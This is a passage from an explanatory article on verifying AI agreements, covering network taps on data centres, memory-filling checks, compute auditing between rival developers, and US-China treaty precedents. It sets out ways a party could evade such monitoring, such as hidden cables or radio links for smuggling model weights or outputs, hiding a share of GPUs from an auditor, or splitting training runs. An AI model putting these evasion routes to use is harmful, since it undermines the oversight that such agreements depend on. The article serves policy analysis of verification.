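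The prover could evade the taps with one hidden cable or radio link. Cankaya aims to keep secret channels below a few kilobits a second, since stopping them completely is much harder. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out the trillion-weight model in the earlier output-budget example would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry nearly 60 words or parts of words a second, enough for an undeclared model to send out a steady stream of advice. A limit that protects weights well may therefore do much less to stop someone from using an undeclared model.

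The taps also miss work that stays inside a group of servers. As an optional check, the verifier could fill the servers' memory with random data and demand random pieces of it back within a very short time. If the data takes up all the memory, there is no room for a hidden model. The check would interrupt a group of servers for tens of minutes, and experiments on it are at an early stage.

Cankaya wants a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and that states could install within weeks or months. Some of the parts don't exist yet. Even a complete system would reveal nothing about a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about, so the states would still need to count chips and gather intelligence.

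Cankaya and Gloria Z broadly agree about what is wrong with today's chips but draw different conclusions. Gloria Z wants more investment in open chip designs that anyone can inspect. For an agreement in the next few years, Cankaya's approach looks more promising, because a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Open designs would be valuable in the longer run, and states could pursue both.

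### Rival companies that agree to slow down

Suppose two rival American developers agree not to start any training run above 10²⁷ operations before a certain date. They can sign a contract and sue each other if it is broken. Neither controls NVIDIA, so both can probably accept an attestation from its chips. They could also give one auditor access to their chip purchases, cloud bills and staff, which rival militaries would not do. That auditing could start with the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised.

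A promise to slow AI development is in one respect harder to verify than a promise to test models. An auditor checking for a forbidden training run has no evaluation score for a secure enclave to sign, and so has to account for how the company uses its computing power.

The accounting can be fairly rough if the limit is high, though. Suppose each company has 100,000 GPUs that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. A company using all of its GPUs would reach a limit of 10²⁷ operations in 116 days. If it hid 5% of them from the auditor, the hidden GPUs would take more than six years to reach that limit, but just over two days to reach the 10²⁴ threshold in MIRI's treaty. Companies that want to delay the largest training runs could therefore use methods that are too imprecise for a strict international ban.

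The contract would have to count all the training that goes into one model, or a company could split a large run into several smaller ones. The limit might also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. The contract can't bind a company that didn't sign it. Competition law could also be an obstacle, since it often restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

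### The United States and China

The designs by Harack and colleagues and by Cankaya are for agreements that states might make. Cankaya supposes a deal between the United States and China and gives sample rules to show what it might require. The discussions that Harack and colleagues cite as highlighting the need for verification were among academics, who can work out what is technically possible but can't commit the US or Chinese government to it. One was a 2024 meeting in Venice of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose contributors included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin.

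Technical verification would require an official text that obliges each state to do something the other can check, such as declaring its data centres, admitting inspectors or installing network taps. Official talks between the two governments, or a hotline for AI incidents, would not meet that requirement. Arms control offers precedents, such as the START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to broadcast their missile test data openly so that each could monitor the other's tests.

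States can also prepare before reaching an agreement. Harack and colleagues recommend that states start tracking AI chips, develop their own secret tests, and let scientists from rival countries discuss verification. They also advise against building AI data centres next to advanced weapons or weapons factories. An inspector learns very little from walking past a rack of AI chips, but if the chips are beside a state's newest missiles, the state may have to keep the inspector out or move the chips.
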